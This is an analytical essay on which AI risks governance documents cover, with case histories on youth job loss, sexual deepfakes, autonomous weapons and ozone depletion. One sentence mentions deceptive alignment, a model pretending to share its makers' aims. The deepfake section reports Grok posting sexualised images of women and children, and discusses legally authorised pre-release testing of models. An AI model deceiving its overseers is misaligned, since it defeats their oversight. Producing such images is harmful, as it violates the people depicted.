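The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents by the AI risks they cover. The initiative built the map with CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology, and the documents come from CSET's archive. The April 2026 update uses the archive as it stood on 23 March.

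The map divides AI risks into 24 categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the categories with the most documents are attacks on AI systems, unreliable or weak performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Those with the fewest are the welfare and rights of AI systems, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power and environmental harm.

Multi-agent risks and power centralisation are thus near the bottom in the counts of both laws and staff. The two counts have very different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence of neglect than either count alone.

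A language model did the sorting. In the pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. They have found that the model too readily classifies a risk as covered when a text contains general language about governance. As a result, the finding that "governance failure" was among the most covered categories is unusable. A note in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* explains that the model doesn't interpret the category well enough.

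Most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those from the federal government, so a risk that European law covers thoroughly could look neglected. Many of the documents have no legal force. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026), a newsletter summary of the update, reports that only 44% of the documents classed as binding law were in force, while 43% were defunct. The overall ranking counts bills that died in committee the same as laws in force.

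#### Where job loss fits

The published rankings don't support a claim that job loss is among the risks lawmakers cover least. "Devaluation of human effort" ranks low, but that category is about AI-made art, writing and inventions undermining the value of what people create. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces MIT's risk data, lists labour-market risks under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality". That category is in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so it ranks somewhere between 6th and 19th.

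### Mentioning a risk and doing something about it

A document can cover a risk without requiring anyone to do anything. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on how they handle 29 risks. For each risk, a document got 0 if it didn't mention the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it made specific requirements or recommendations, and 3 if it also included enforcement, such as audits or penalties.

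The average was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories and looked at how each instrument treated each one. In 58% of cases the instrument didn't address the category, and in another 30% it only mentioned it. In just 2% of cases did the instrument have both provisions and enforcement for the category, and nearly all of these were in two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

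Alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, at 0.30. Even alignment and control had large gaps, which are easy to miss from the average alone. Hardly any of the 21 instruments dealt with monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its makers' aims.

Companies' own policies received some of the highest scores. Anthropic's safety policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. But a company can weaken its own policy when a competitor gets ahead, and no voluntary policy in the comparison had enforcement. Company policies also did little about dangers that companies have less reason to address, such as economic risks, on which Anthropic's scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0.0.

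Franklin concludes that another declaration or voluntary framework would add little value, but that the ability to inspect and penalise companies is scarce. If so, the existing rules make an additional inspector more valuable.

Franklin's other conclusion, that new governance would bring the highest returns in the least covered categories, doesn't follow from the scores. Suppose one law deals with a risk completely and the other 20 instruments ignore it. The average is 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14. If all 21 only mention the risk, the average is 1, although none requires anyone to act. The first risk has the lower score, yet it may need less work.

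Franklin looked only at AI governance documents, which leaves out general laws that also address AI risks. Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their jobs to AI, for example, and competition law already applies to AI companies. Several of the 21 instruments are company policies on testing dangerous models, which wouldn't be expected to cover help for displaced workers. The scores are also one person's judgements, though Franklin published the excerpts behind them so that others can dispute them.

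### How coverage compares with public worries

Large majorities of Americans want the government to protect workers from AI and to keep AI under human control. In Franklin's scores, control is the best-covered category and economic risks are the worst covered. Most Americans also oppose having an AI data centre in their community, yet environmental harm is among the five least covered risks in the MIT map. Local planning decisions may address data centres but not appear in an archive of mostly federal documents.

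Franklin's explanation is that governance follows what institutions can already do. AI companies already test their models, so a rule about testing is fairly easy to write. A response to job loss would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly suggests that coverage may depend on whether legal and technical tools for a risk already exist. If this is right, public concern leads to law most readily where a workable tool exists. If a widely feared risk lacks such a tool, developing one could be worth much more than raising public concern further.

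Expert opinion doesn't match the coverage closely either. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which 272 experts judged the same 24 categories that the governance map uses. They named power centralisation as one of the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm in the next five years. They also gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if companies and governments took practical precautions. These included power centralisation and environmental harm, two of the least covered risks, and the category that contains job loss. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100bn, so these percentages aren't estimates of the chance of extinction.

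The comparison with experts is cleaner than the one with polls because it uses the same list of risks, but Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, caution that differences in method limit how directly MIT's datasets can be compared. Polls are harder to match with the counts because a question about "jobs" may cover several of the map's categories, and McAleese's headcount doesn't include the economists who study AI and employment.

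These figures show that the public can widely fear a risk without there being plenty of people working on it or laws addressing it. They can't show whether concern increases coverage, since a poorly covered risk might have had even less coverage without public concern. A researcher could test this by repeating the counts every year and checking whether coverage grows faster for risks that people have become more worried about.

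The counts also can't be used to rank risks by the value of the next contribution, because a low number may mean that nobody has a useful idea. They are more useful for deciding where to ask about unfunded work. For example, McAleese's list contains only two groups devoted to multi-agent alignment, so a donor could quickly find out whether either has good work that it can't afford to do.

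## Case histories: job loss, sexual deepfakes and autonomous weapons

Tracing a risk from the first worries to the eventual response can reveal details that counts of staff and laws miss, such as which subproblem remained neglected and whether one more contribution to it would have made a difference. Job loss, sexual deepfakes and autonomous weapons have all frightened many people, but the responses have been very different.

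### Job loss

Fear that AI would take jobs spread before there was much evidence that it was doing so. Most Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) only 5% expected it to increase them. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports similar concern in France but describes the net effect on employment as uncertain.

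Economists responded quickly. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave them a clear date for before-and-after comparisons, and payroll firms and statistical offices already had the data.

#### Three countries, three answers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers. It found no widespread displacement, but by June 2026 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

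The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, and dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than from job losses.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising in those where AI mainly helps people do their work.

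In France, the central bank and the business school HEC Paris studied more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI after November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was much smaller for older workers. But young people in exposed jobs also left them less often. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the number of permanent contracts ending fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When hiring and departures both fall, staff numbers can stay the same while school-leavers and graduates find it harder to get hired. Banque de France's *Generative AI* found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and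 other firms.

By contrast, a Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | Employment | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Jobs more exposed to AI | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
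| Jobs less exposed to AI | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |
| Latest data | June 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |

The Canadian hiring rate fell by about 6% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people and by nearly 18% in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to US tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. The hiring rate for jobs that involve a lot of coding had fallen from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people then.

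Even within Canada, findings on AI and employment depend on the comparison. The Bank of Canada looked at changes since 2019 and found that unemployed workers had more difficulty finding jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, though people in exposed jobs were no more likely to lose or leave them. An earlier paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew regardless of exposure between November 2022 and December 2025.

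Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the American gap. Their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before many people used generative AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, called the diagnosis flawed and thought the pattern was probably not an early sign of AI's effects. Since then the gap has kept growing, well after interest rates peaked, which makes higher rates a less convincing explanation on their own.

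Together, the studies are moderately good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter some exposed occupations. They are much weaker evidence about how much of this is due to AI, and none shows mass unemployment.

#### Is measurement well served?

It is partly true that plenty of people measure AI's effect on jobs. The Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson works now updates its main results every month, and central banks and statistical offices have data that ordinary researchers can't get. Another chart of employment by age and exposure to AI would probably add little.

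Measurement as a whole is fairly crowded, but little of that work can identify the cause, so a study that could would add much more. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews the many attempts to compare employment trends with measures of exposure. These measures estimate which tasks AI could do, but not whether a particular employer uses it for them. The French researchers went further by linking hiring records to a survey of firms' use of AI. Someone who persuaded several hundred employers to share when they introduced AI, and for which tasks, could help more than another team using the same payroll data.

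How much the cause of a job loss matters depends on the policy. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs whether the reason is AI, a tariff or a bankrupt customer. A programme only for people displaced by AI would need a way to decide who qualifies. The United States has tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962 and offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Officials had to investigate whether trade had caused each group of job losses. Doing this for AI would be harder, because a firm can stop hiring junior staff without recording the reason.

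#### What has been designed and what it would cost

Governments already have several policies that they could expand:

- **Unemployment insurance** is in force, but most US states pay it for at most 26 weeks. That suits someone who will soon find similar work better than someone whose occupation is disappearing.
- **Retraining and income support** existed under Trade Adjustment Assistance, but the US government lost its authority to approve new groups of workers in July 2022.
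- **Wage insurance**, also part of that programme, paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A translator who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year. A million such people would cost $10bn over the two years.
- **A basic income** of $1,000 a month for every US adult would cost more than $3tn a year before any savings on other benefits. No country has a permanent programme of this size.

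These policies were mostly designed for people who lose a job they already have, but the American and French evidence points to a fall in hiring. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job as a translator has no previous wage to insure and, in many places, no claim to unemployment benefits. The existing programmes therefore largely miss the group that the 2026 studies suggest is having the most trouble.

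A hiring subsidy would reach this group, but its cost would depend on the details of its design. Le Monde Informatique reports that employers in France's most exposed occupations make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people each year. If this is the whole 28.3% fall, they used to make about 265,000 a year and now make about 190,000. Suppose a subsidy of €5,000 per hire brought back 20,000 of them. The government would also pay for the 190,000 hires that would have happened anyway, so the total would be €1.05bn, or €52,500 for each additional hire. A designer who found a way to exclude half of the hires that needed no subsidy could nearly halve the cost.

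Some people work on parts of this problem. Chandar is studying which workers will find it hardest to adjust and where governments should target support. Brookings describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are most exposed and which are most likely to adapt. DG Trésor says public authorities will need to help affected workers change occupation. Labour ministries and welfare economists also know a lot about retraining and benefits, even if they wouldn't describe themselves as working on AI.

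But a government can know which workers need help without having a programme ready to help them. In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report job losses due to AI. The bill would improve the data but wouldn't pay workers who lose their jobs.

The claim that policy design is neglected is thus roughly right for new entrants to the workforce and for job losses too large for ordinary insurance to handle, but wrong for ordinary redundancies. An extra economist could write a costed programme with a trigger, such as a rule that payments start when youth employment in certain occupations falls by a set amount. Politicians have little reason to fund such a programme while total employment holds up. As with other proposals drafted before a policy window opens, most of its value would come from having it ready if conditions worsen.

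### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added to them. At first, making one took some technical skill. By 2023, cheap apps could make one from an ordinary photograph, and school pupils were using them to make deepfakes of classmates.

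Two cases made the problem hard for American politicians to ignore. In October 2023, a pupil in Texas made fake nude images of several girls at his school and shared them on Snapchat. The mother of one of the girls, a 14-year-old, sought help from Senator Ted Cruz after struggling to get the images removed. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift received tens of millions of views on X.

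#### From outrage to a law

Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without opposition, the House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, less than a year after its introduction. Congress passed very little other legislation on AI during that time.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence for publishing them is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

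The criminal rules applied immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can now take action against those that don't comply. This gives victims stronger recourse than appealing to a company's help desk. The FTC can also check compliance fairly easily, because requests and removals are both timestamped.

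Public concern led to useful work quickly in this case, mainly by getting legislators to spend time on the problem. The government didn't need to fund a new field of research or employ thousands of people, and the platforms bear most of the cost of removals. Once the law was in force, another campaigner asking Congress to criminalise the same conduct could have achieved almost nothing.

The Act applies mainly after someone has published an image. The victim has to learn that the image exists, find the platform hosting it and request its removal. By then, other people may have saved it, and a slightly altered copy may require another request. The federal crime doesn't cover someone who makes an image but never publishes or threatens to publish it. The law can also be hard to enforce against sites based abroad. Digital-rights groups warned that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to remove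 lawful images, since platforms face less legal risk from removing too much than from removing too little.

Late in 2025, users of X began asking its AI system, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted sexualised images of women and children in public replies. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. A right to have such images removed could help the people shown, but it didn't stop a large company from releasing a tool that would make the images. Preventing a model from making them requires work before its release, including tests.

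#### When testing is itself a crime

The law obstructed those tests for images of children. In Britain, as in many other countries, it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including realistic ones made with AI. The law is strict because each exception could give an offender an excuse. But a tester who tried to find out whether a model could produce such an image might commit a crime if it did, so developers and child-protection groups couldn't fully check a model's safeguards.

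Testers had no legal authority to do this work, and neither more public concern about these images nor more money for testing would have changed that. If a foundation had offered £5m to hire 20 testers, their lawyers would have told them not to start.

In November 2025, the British government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child abuse material. The testing would be subject to conditions meant to keep any illegal material secure and protect the testers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, welcomed the proposal. It had recorded 426 reports of AI-made abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

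Such a permission changes which contributions are most valuable. Before it, a lawyer who could draft a narrow exception and an official willing to propose it were far more valuable than another tester. Afterwards, each qualified tester becomes more valuable because they can do work that was previously impossible. Legal work and testing are therefore complementary, and measuring crowdedness by counting everyone working against online child abuse would not have shown that the permission was missing.

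Fixing this would have taken very few people. The subproblem was small and specific, and it might have remained unsolved for years longer while the wider problem received enormous attention. Some of it is still unsolved, since British authorisation doesn't protect a company's staff in another country from that country's laws. A lawyer helping a second government write a careful exception could build on the British one.

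### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person may launch a drone, for instance, and its software then chooses which vehicle to hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws that protect people in war, notes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the user may not know exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

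The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) traces the first public warnings about autonomous weapons to UN human rights experts and campaigning organisations. The Stop Killer Robots coalition began its campaign in April 2013. That November, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

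#### Thirteen years of talks

The campaign put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda before most armies had them. Formal discussions began in Geneva in 2014, and a group of government experts took them over in 2017. According to SIPRI, the group's task from 2024 to 2026 was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the result should be legally binding.

Many governments favoured a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war and restrict all others. For example, the rules might ban a weapon whose effects its user can't predict, but allow one that attacks only incoming missiles within a small area. Governments still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

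The group worked by consensus, so every government had to accept the result. In March 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin (2026) that progress was urgently needed. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group finished on 5 September with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called significantly watered down. By then, though, a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules.

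At a conference in November, after five days of talks and a final night of negotiation, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and their opposition weakened the agreement, which left open whether the instrument would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the effort to establish rules as having run aground. A diplomat from a country that favoured new laws called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

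Campaigners seem to have kept autonomous weapons under discussion and won an agreement to put something in writing, but the weapons arrived before any rules did. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both say that armies already use them or appear to.

The consensus rule greatly reduces the value of gaining another supporter. If support rises from 100 countries to 101 and Russia still objects, the proposal still fails. In this forum, another supporter helps only if it can persuade the opponents or offer them a compromise. Supporters could instead take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, or write a treaty among themselves. Each additional supporter would then matter more, but the countries with the largest arsenals could refuse to join.

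#### Founders Pledge's case against focusing on a ban

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, argued in 2022 that the campaign had directed attention to the wrong solution. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, wrote that "killer robots" received much more media attention and funding than other military uses of AI. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* gives three reasons why the problem remained neglected despite this attention. The largest organisations focused on humanitarian harm, few people studied how these systems could start or worsen a war between major powers, and the most popular remedy, a formal ban, was not the most tractable one.

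The worry is that speed and misunderstanding could lead to a major war. Suppose two countries have naval drones in the same strait. One drone misidentifies a patrol boat and fires, and the other side's drones respond within seconds. Each government may believe that the other ordered an attack. An AI system that advises commanders could also contribute to a war if they trust its warning of a missile launch too much.

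Founders Pledge wanted donors to fund research on these dangers and confidence-building measures, arrangements that help rivals avoid a war neither wants. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) proposed standards for sharing information and notifying other countries about AI-enabled systems. In the example, the two navies could agree to announce drone exercises in advance, keep the drones a certain distance from crewed ships, and use a hotline after an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a comparable agreement about ships and aircraft in 1972, during the Cold War.

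Such measures have a practical advantage over a treaty that needs 128 governments, because two rivals can agree on them without anyone else and neither has to give up a weapon it wants.

#### How well the argument holds up

The claim about attention is convincing. The proposed treaty has a worldwide campaign, the Red Cross and 13 years of UN meetings behind it. No comparable movement has formed around confidence-building measures, such as announcing drone exercises in advance, probably because it is hard to rally the public around them.

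But there has been some work on these measures, though not much. CNAS was working on them before Founders Pledge published its report, and the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) has a project on them, described in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governments have also discussed responsible military AI at a series of summits known as REAIM. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that an expert commission advising that process recommended a permanent dialogue between countries and a rule that AI must never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

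It is harder to show that the campaign for a ban takes resources away from these measures. A donor who gives to a human rights group because of civilian deaths might never have funded a meeting between retired generals. The campaign may even have helped by making military AI a subject that diplomats expect to discuss. Founders Pledge's case for its own priorities doesn't depend on showing that the campaign diverted resources, since the next dollar could still do more good in the smaller field.

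The best example in favour of dialogue came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A similar commitment entered US law a few weeks later. Four years after its report, Founders Pledge wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* that its fund had paid for US–China dialogues on AI that preceded these steps. Much of that money went on meeting costs such as conference rooms and coffee.

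The order of events fits the claim that the meetings helped, but it doesn't show that they did, and Founders Pledge is judging its own grants. The US had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, so the agreement may have required little new from Washington, though a public commitment from Beijing was new. Dialogues are cheap enough that a small effect would justify them. If a $1m series of meetings reduced the chance of a war that would kill ten million people by one in 100,000, it would save 100 lives on average, at $10,000 each. If the reduction was one in ten million, the cost would be $1m a life. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the case for dialogues depends on judgement about whether they matter.

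Dialogue has since run into one of the obstacles that Founders Pledge saw to a treaty. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, notes that the 2025 US security strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that arguing for ideal rules was increasingly like "screaming into the void". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* describes the United States stepping back and discusses whether medium-sized powers could lead on confidence-building measures instead. These powers could share methods for testing weapons and reporting accidents, but they couldn't by themselves prevent American and Chinese drones from misinterpreting each other's actions.

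#### The campaigners' answer

Campaigners say they care about larger wars as well as individual victims. Human Rights Watch includes security among its reasons for wanting rules. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that these weapons make wars more likely to start and escalate, possibly to nuclear war. If he is right, limiting the weapons would reduce the danger that Founders Pledge wants to address.

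They also argue that states should agree on rules now, while many are willing and a draft exists. Stop Killer Robots saw the November conference as the time to move from years of shared understanding to negotiations. A notification agreement between two navies wouldn't help a civilian whom a drone mistook for a soldier, and it would do little about attacks outside war. Founders Pledge itself cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 75% chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. A treaty that restricted production and sales might make such weapons harder to get, though their parts are often ordinary commercial goods.

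Supporters of a treaty without the major powers often point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of the world did, and the ban made the weapons far less acceptable. The precedent is encouraging only up to a point, since five members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, announced in 2025 that they were leaving because they felt threatened. A ban is easiest to keep when the weapon isn't very useful, and armies regard autonomous weapons as extremely useful. In April 2026, for example, the US military announced a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

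Founders Pledge was probably right in 2022 that a donor could do more by funding dialogue than by giving more to the public campaign. The comparison is closer now because governments have two years to write an instrument, and a lawyer who also understands targeting software could influence definitions that will be hard to change later. A general petition in a country that already supports binding rules would still add little. A small private channel between American and Chinese officers could be very valuable, but it would achieve almost nothing unless both governments allowed it.

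### Why the responses differed

| | Job loss | Sexual deepfakes | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Hard to identify, since many were never hired | Identifiable people, including schoolchildren | Mostly soldiers and civilians in war zones |
| Who is responsible | Disputed | The person who publishes the image, and a platform that leaves it up | Armies and governments |
| Legal remedy | Expensive, and unclear for new entrants | Cheap for the government | Requires powerful states to limit their own weapons |
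| Main response so far | Research and older general programmes | A federal law in under a year | An agreement to draft rules |
| Work still scarce | Causes, and help for people never hired | Lawful testing before release | Drafting that opponents might accept, and contact between rival militaries |

Sexual deepfakes had visible victims, an identifiable culprit and a cheap legal remedy, which all seem to help turn concern into action. A senator could meet a girl whose classmate had made sexual images of her, say what the classmate had done, and vote to make it a crime without raising taxes. Job loss has no comparable culprit. Restricting autonomous weapons would require agreement from the governments that most want the weapons, among others.

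These three cases were hand-picked, so they suggest this explanation but don't prove it. The deepfake law was national, whereas weapons rules need international agreement, and few powerful interests openly defended the right to publish fake nude images. Either difference could explain why the deepfake law passed quickly just as well as the three features do. Voice-cloning fraud would be a useful fourth case, because its victims are sympathetic and easy to find, but the criminals are often anonymous and abroad. If legislators dealt with it as quickly and effectively as they did with sexual deepfakes, an identifiable culprit would seem less important.

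## Case histories: the ozone layer, pandemics and climate change

People feared ozone depletion, pandemics and climate change long before they feared AI, so it is easier to see what public concern about them led to and what work still wasn't done.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the ozone layer intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

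Americans reacted quickly, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO 2025), and the US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

Public attention then faded, while manufacturers used more and more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronics. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes. The first wave of concern had dealt with the CFC use that shoppers could see and easily give up.

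In 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required its members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

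#### Why concern was enough

Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A ban therefore gave DuPont a chance to sell more expensive substitutes.

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country acted, which is an unusually strong reason to pay for something that helps everyone. Sunstein cites an official estimate that acting alone would cost the country $21bn and bring benefits of about $1.4tn, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. With the treaty, the benefits would rise to about $3.6tn for the same cost.

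The treaty also gave reluctant countries a reason to join, because members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members. Each country that joined left those still outside with fewer possible trading partners, which gave them more reason to join. The talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, have no such effect. A fund created in 1990 helps poorer members pay for the switch to substitutes. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, a rare outcome according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

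#### Did individuals still matter?

The British scientists made their discovery 11 years after the first alarm, using measurements that their institute had been taking since the 1950s. Someone else would probably have made the same discovery soon. A Japanese scientist had reported low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1984, and NASA's satellites had also recorded the loss, although the agency's software had marked the readings as suspect.

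Even so, acting slightly sooner could do a lot of good. The world produced roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, so bringing the whole phase-out forward by one month would have prevented about 80,000 tonnes of production. Some CFCs stay in the air for around a century.

Public concern also didn't remove the need for skilled negotiators. In 1987, some members of the US government were trying to weaken the country's position on limiting CFCs, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme, had to find limits that the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union would all accept. We can't know what others would have achieved in their place, but one more capable person in those talks was probably worth far more than one more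 campaigner against CFC spray cans, which the United States had banned nine years earlier.

#### Recovery and a forgotten exemption

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. In 2022, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

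The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual weather. NOAA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak levels.

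One part of the ozone problem went almost unnoticed for decades. The treaty doesn't limit feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. In the 1990s, experts thought that only about 0.5% of these chemicals would leak and that their use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates typical leakage at 3.6%. Use of feedstocks also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The leaks are therefore about 19 times as large as they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped.

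| Share of feedstock that leaks | Year chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level |
|---|---|
| About 3.6%, as now | 2073 |
| 0.5%, as experts once assumed | 2066 |
| None | 2065 |

These dates are for the middle latitudes. They are later than the 2040 forecast because they are based on levels of the chemicals that destroy ozone. Ozone itself can recover sooner as greenhouse gases cool the upper atmosphere.

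Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* explains that part of the leakage comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs. In MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*, Susan Solomon, who helped to link CFCs to the ozone hole, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system". Well-run factories were thought able to keep leaks to 0.5%, so someone who persuaded governments to require this could bring recovery forward by several years, even though the world has long considered the problem solved.

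Researchers found the leaks because they kept measuring the air. Emissions of one feedstock, carbon tetrachloride, were too high to have come from the known sources alone. Measurements also exposed cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Researchers later used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

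Yet the monitoring network is shrinking, and WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed on $695m for its fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335m carried over from earlier years. At the same meeting they discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the Global South, but couldn't agree on issues such as the arrangements for host countries. More money for the fund might do little while it has so much left over, and a lawyer who could settle the terms for one station might achieve more.

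### Pandemics

Covid-19 was about as vivid as a warning about a risk can be. Almost everyone alive experienced the pandemic, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

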